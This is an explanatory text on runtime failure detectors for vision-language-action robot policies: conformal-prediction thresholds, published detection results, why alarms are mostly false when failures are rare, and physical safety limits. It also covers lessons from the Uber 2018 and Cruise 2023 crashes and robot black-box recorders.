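A failure detector scores a running policy at each step and warns that it is likely to fail when the score crosses a threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two common scores. One measures how unusual the policy's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data, and the other measures how much its successive plans differ. Many VLAs plan a stretch of movement, carry out part of it and plan again, so successive plans overlap. If the old plan has the hand at 40 cm one second from now and the new plan has it at 55 cm, something may be wrong. However, a policy that always goes to 40 cm makes consistent plans even when the mug is somewhere else, so the second score misses that failure.

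To set the threshold, engineers often use conformal prediction, a statistical method that in its basic form needs only recordings of successful runs. Suppose the canteen has recorded 99 successful runs and the highest score in each. An engineer who wants false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs sorts these 99 scores and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. The next successful run is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking, and only ten of these are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. With n successful runs and a chosen false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

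k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. A detector that drew random numbers would have a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it would catch only 10% of the failures. The guarantee requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a threshold that changes during the run:

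threshold at time t = μₜ + hₜ.

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that time, and hₜ is a margin. The margins are wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α. FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network turns each observation into a list of numbers Z that looks like ordinary random noise if the observation is familiar. The score is the squared length |Z|², which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

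The detector SAFE, which also learns from failures, is a small network that reads the internal activity of the VLA's last layer. It is trained to give high scores at every step of a failed run and low scores at every step of a successful one. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

### How many failures detectors catch in time

FAIL-Detect's average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not, so random alarms would get 50%. Both figures use whichever score worked best in each test, so a company that has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

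On simulated tasks that SAFE had not been trained on, a failed run got a higher score than a successful one in about 78% of comparisons. A simpler method, which compares the VLA's activity with stored examples of success and failure, reached 74%. But these comparisons use the highest score from the whole run, including the part after the mistake. In two examples with a real robot arm, SAFE's alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

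In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a detector using only the part of each failed run before the mistake. They used Gemini to mark when each mistake became apparent in the videos. An alarm counted as timely if it sounded at or before that moment. The table shows results in percent for GR00T N1.7 in simulation, with thresholds set by conformal prediction.

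| Chosen false-alarm rate | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures flagged in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures flagged in time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.3 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 35.3 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 72.9 | 37.2 | 61.8 |
| 30 | 28.6 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 77.3 |

On familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate was on average close to the rate the engineer had chosen, though individual thresholds often gave a rate above or below it. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate was up to almost twice the chosen rate. An engineer who chose 30% would have got an alarm in more than half of the successful runs.

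On a real arm, the detector did worse. Averaged over all false-alarm rates up to 40%, it flagged 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones. Random alarms would average 20% at most. The detector's figures are uncertain because only 12 to 14 successful runs were available to set each threshold.

Even an early alarm may leave little time to act. The most common failure on the real arm was a missed grasp, which became apparent 4.7 seconds into the run on average, so an alarm one second into the run would leave less than four seconds. A program can pause the arm in that time, but a person supervising ten arms may not be able to.

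The detector also predicts what kind of failure is coming, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, which would be a simple form of explanation. For new tasks on the real arm, its top prediction was right 21.7% of the time, with each kind of failure counted equally, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### What an alarm means when failures are rare

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is right is

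πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α),

where π is the share of runs that fail, β is the share of failures that raise an alarm, and α is the share of successes that do. Suppose the canteen arm fails in 2% of 1,000 runs a day, and a good detector catches 80% of the failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. It then raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. At two minutes per alarm, the supervisor would spend nearly four hours a day on a single arm, and six out of seven alarms would be false.

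Published figures can look much better because the test runs contain many failures. For simulated data in which more than half of the runs failed, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71% of alarms are right if the detector flags at least 35% of failures in time and at most 20% of successes. With the canteen's failure rate of 2%, the same formula gives a minimum of only about 3%. As a robot fails less often, its detector needs a lower false-alarm rate for people to keep responding to its alarms.

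### Detectors in unfamiliar conditions

Operators need warnings most when conditions have changed, but that is when a detector's threshold set on ordinary runs is least reliable. In simulation, FAIL-Detect's thresholds still worked after Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm in the middle of a run. On the real robot, they either started with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula or replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. Most of the detectors they tested did worse under these changes, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

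Setting new alarm thresholds using successful runs from the changed conditions can help, but the company has to know what those conditions will be and run the robot in them first, which is much the same work as testing. Xu and colleagues also point out that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm, though an operator who only needs the towels folded might disagree.

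In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a detector on 1,400 simulated runs of OpenVLA under seven kinds of change, such as a moved camera or different lighting. By action 60 of at most 220, the alarm had sounded in 84% of the runs that later failed, but also in 51% of those that later succeeded. When only the detector's score at action 60 counted, the figures were 71% and 13%. An alarm light that goes out when the score falls again would therefore bother the operator much less than one that stays on, but it would miss more failures.

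In the same runs, unfamiliar conditions alone were a poor warning of failure. When objects were rearranged, 27.5% of runs failed, and when the camera was moved, 77.5% failed. Zhu and colleagues' system first checks whether the scene is unfamiliar and computes a failure score only if it is. Of the 1,400 runs, 216 would have received no score because the system classified the scene as familiar, and 45 of those 216 failed.

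Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train the failure detector SAFE and set its threshold. This improved the detector for two VLAs on a real arm. For one of them, π0, its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that sounded in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. This comparison is unfair to the detector because F1 ignores successful runs with no alarm, but it is a useful check on any improvement reported in F1 alone.

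Another approach is to set no threshold when none can be shown to meet the requirements. Podolinsky and colleagues test each possible threshold against two requirements, a maximum share of false alarms and a minimum share of failures flagged in time. They keep a threshold only if the recorded runs show with 90% confidence that it meets both. With a maximum of 20% false alarms, the program found a suitable threshold in only seven of 14 experiments. In those seven, the detector had 15.5% false alarms on new tasks and flagged 37.0% of failures in time. Ordinary conformal prediction with a chosen rate of 10% gave almost the same results, so much of the improvement seems to come from a stricter threshold. A buyer may benefit more from being told when no threshold is suitable, because this would show before the first shift that the detector cannot do what the contract requires.

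### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

Besides a speed limit near people, a safety controller between the policy and the motors can enforce a force limit and stop the arm when somebody comes too close. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the hand moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The controller needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the hand then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. In these 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres, and the hand covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. The controller therefore has to start reacting while they are at least 0.89 metres apart.

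If the hand moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, about 0.31 metres is enough. A slower hand also does less damage, because a mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so halving the speed quarters the energy. These calculations don't involve the network's weights, so they remain valid after the supplier retrains the policy.

The limits depend on working sensors and brakes, though, and they cover only some kinds of harm. An arm that stays within all of them can still drop a glass or slowly pour hot coffee over somebody's hand. The limits also slow the work, since an arm that stops whenever somebody is within 0.89 metres will shelve few cups in a busy canteen.

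### Logs, replays and changed replays

After an accident, investigators have to explain one known event, and they have far more time than an operator in the middle of a shift. They can use recordings in three ways:

| Method | What investigators do | What they could find in the canteen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Read the recorded images, forces, commands and times | The fingers opened over the dark tile while the grip was still firm |
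| Replay | Feed the recorded inputs to the same network again | The network returns "open" in 20 of 20 replays |
| Changed replay | Change one input and feed in the rest as before | With a light tile in the image, the network never returns "open" |

The log rules out a slip, but only the changed replay tests whether the tile caused the release. The unchanged replay shows that the network's response to these inputs was not due to chance, and engineers can use it to examine internal activity that nobody recorded at the time.

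A changed replay is reliable for only one decision at a time, because once the network chooses a different movement, the recorded images no longer match what the robot would have seen. Investigators then need a simulator or a real arm to find out how the run would have ended, and they have to guess how people nearby would have reacted.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or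 correctly predicted her path.

The log shows that the software labelled Herzberg differently over time, including as "vehicle" and "other". Smart Cities Dive reports that because of these changes the system could not predict where she was going, and that it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in such an emergency and relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

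The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor handling of safety risks as a contributing one. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Such safeguards can work even when the main system is wrong, and Uber made them available again after the crash.

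Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the NTSB its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This replay changed the software but kept the event the same, and it suggests that the new version would have handled this event better. But Uber had made extensive changes, so the result alone is not enough to tell which of them mattered, or how the car would respond to a different person with a different bicycle.

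Uber's engineers knew that the car would not brake hard in an emergency, and they could have tested how it responded to people crossing away from crosswalks. The driver could have learned both beforehand from a manual. But the particular series of wrong labels became known only through the crash, and even a driver who knew about such errors could not have told while driving that one was happening.

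### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then landed in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned one report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines their timelines, with times relative to the moment when the taxi hit her:

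| Time in seconds | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| −4.8 | The taxi's own predictions have the other car and the pedestrian on paths that could collide, but the software does not consider this |
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
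| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her for about six metres |

Exponent calculated that the taxi would not have touched the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It could work this out from speeds and distances, without explaining the network. The software contributed to the dragging by misjudging where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so a log that recorded only faults might have contained nothing about the cause.

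The taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected when it was already pulling over, so no explanation on their screens could have helped them stop the dragging from starting. They could have known beforehand that the taxi was designed to pull over after some collisions, but it took the later inquiry to find that it might do so with a person underneath. A fixed rule to stay put after any collision until a person has looked would have prevented the dragging even if nobody had foreseen these errors. It would also leave more taxis standing in traffic after minor bumps.

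What people see of an event also depends on where the recording ends. The taxi first sent remote staff a three-second video that showed only the collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### A flight recorder for robots

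Aircraft accident investigators can rely on a flight data recorder. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. It would continuously record the time, what the robot senses and does, and relevant parts of its internal state. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) consider such a recorder essential. They want investigators to have details of the events before and during an accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decision-making.

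For a VLA, the last part is harder than it was for the two cars. Their software recognised objects and predicted their paths in separate steps, so investigators could read labels such as "vehicle" in the log. A VLA may go from images to motor commands without producing any such label. Its recorder should therefore store everything needed for a replay, including the camera images, the instruction, the joint readings and forces, the exact version of the weights, and any random numbers the model starts from. Without those numbers, a model like π0.5 may produce a different movement in the replay, and investigators could not tell whether they had reproduced the original decision.

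The amount of data is manageable. Two cameras, each recording ten 224 × 224 pixel images a second, together produce about 3 megabytes a second, or 87 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift before compression. The recorder could overwrite old data and automatically keep the last hour whenever somebody presses the stop button or a sensor detects an impact. It should also keep recording for several minutes afterwards, since the Cruise taxi caused some of the harm after it first stopped. In a home, the recorder would film the family all day, so its owner needs to know who can see the data and when they are deleted.
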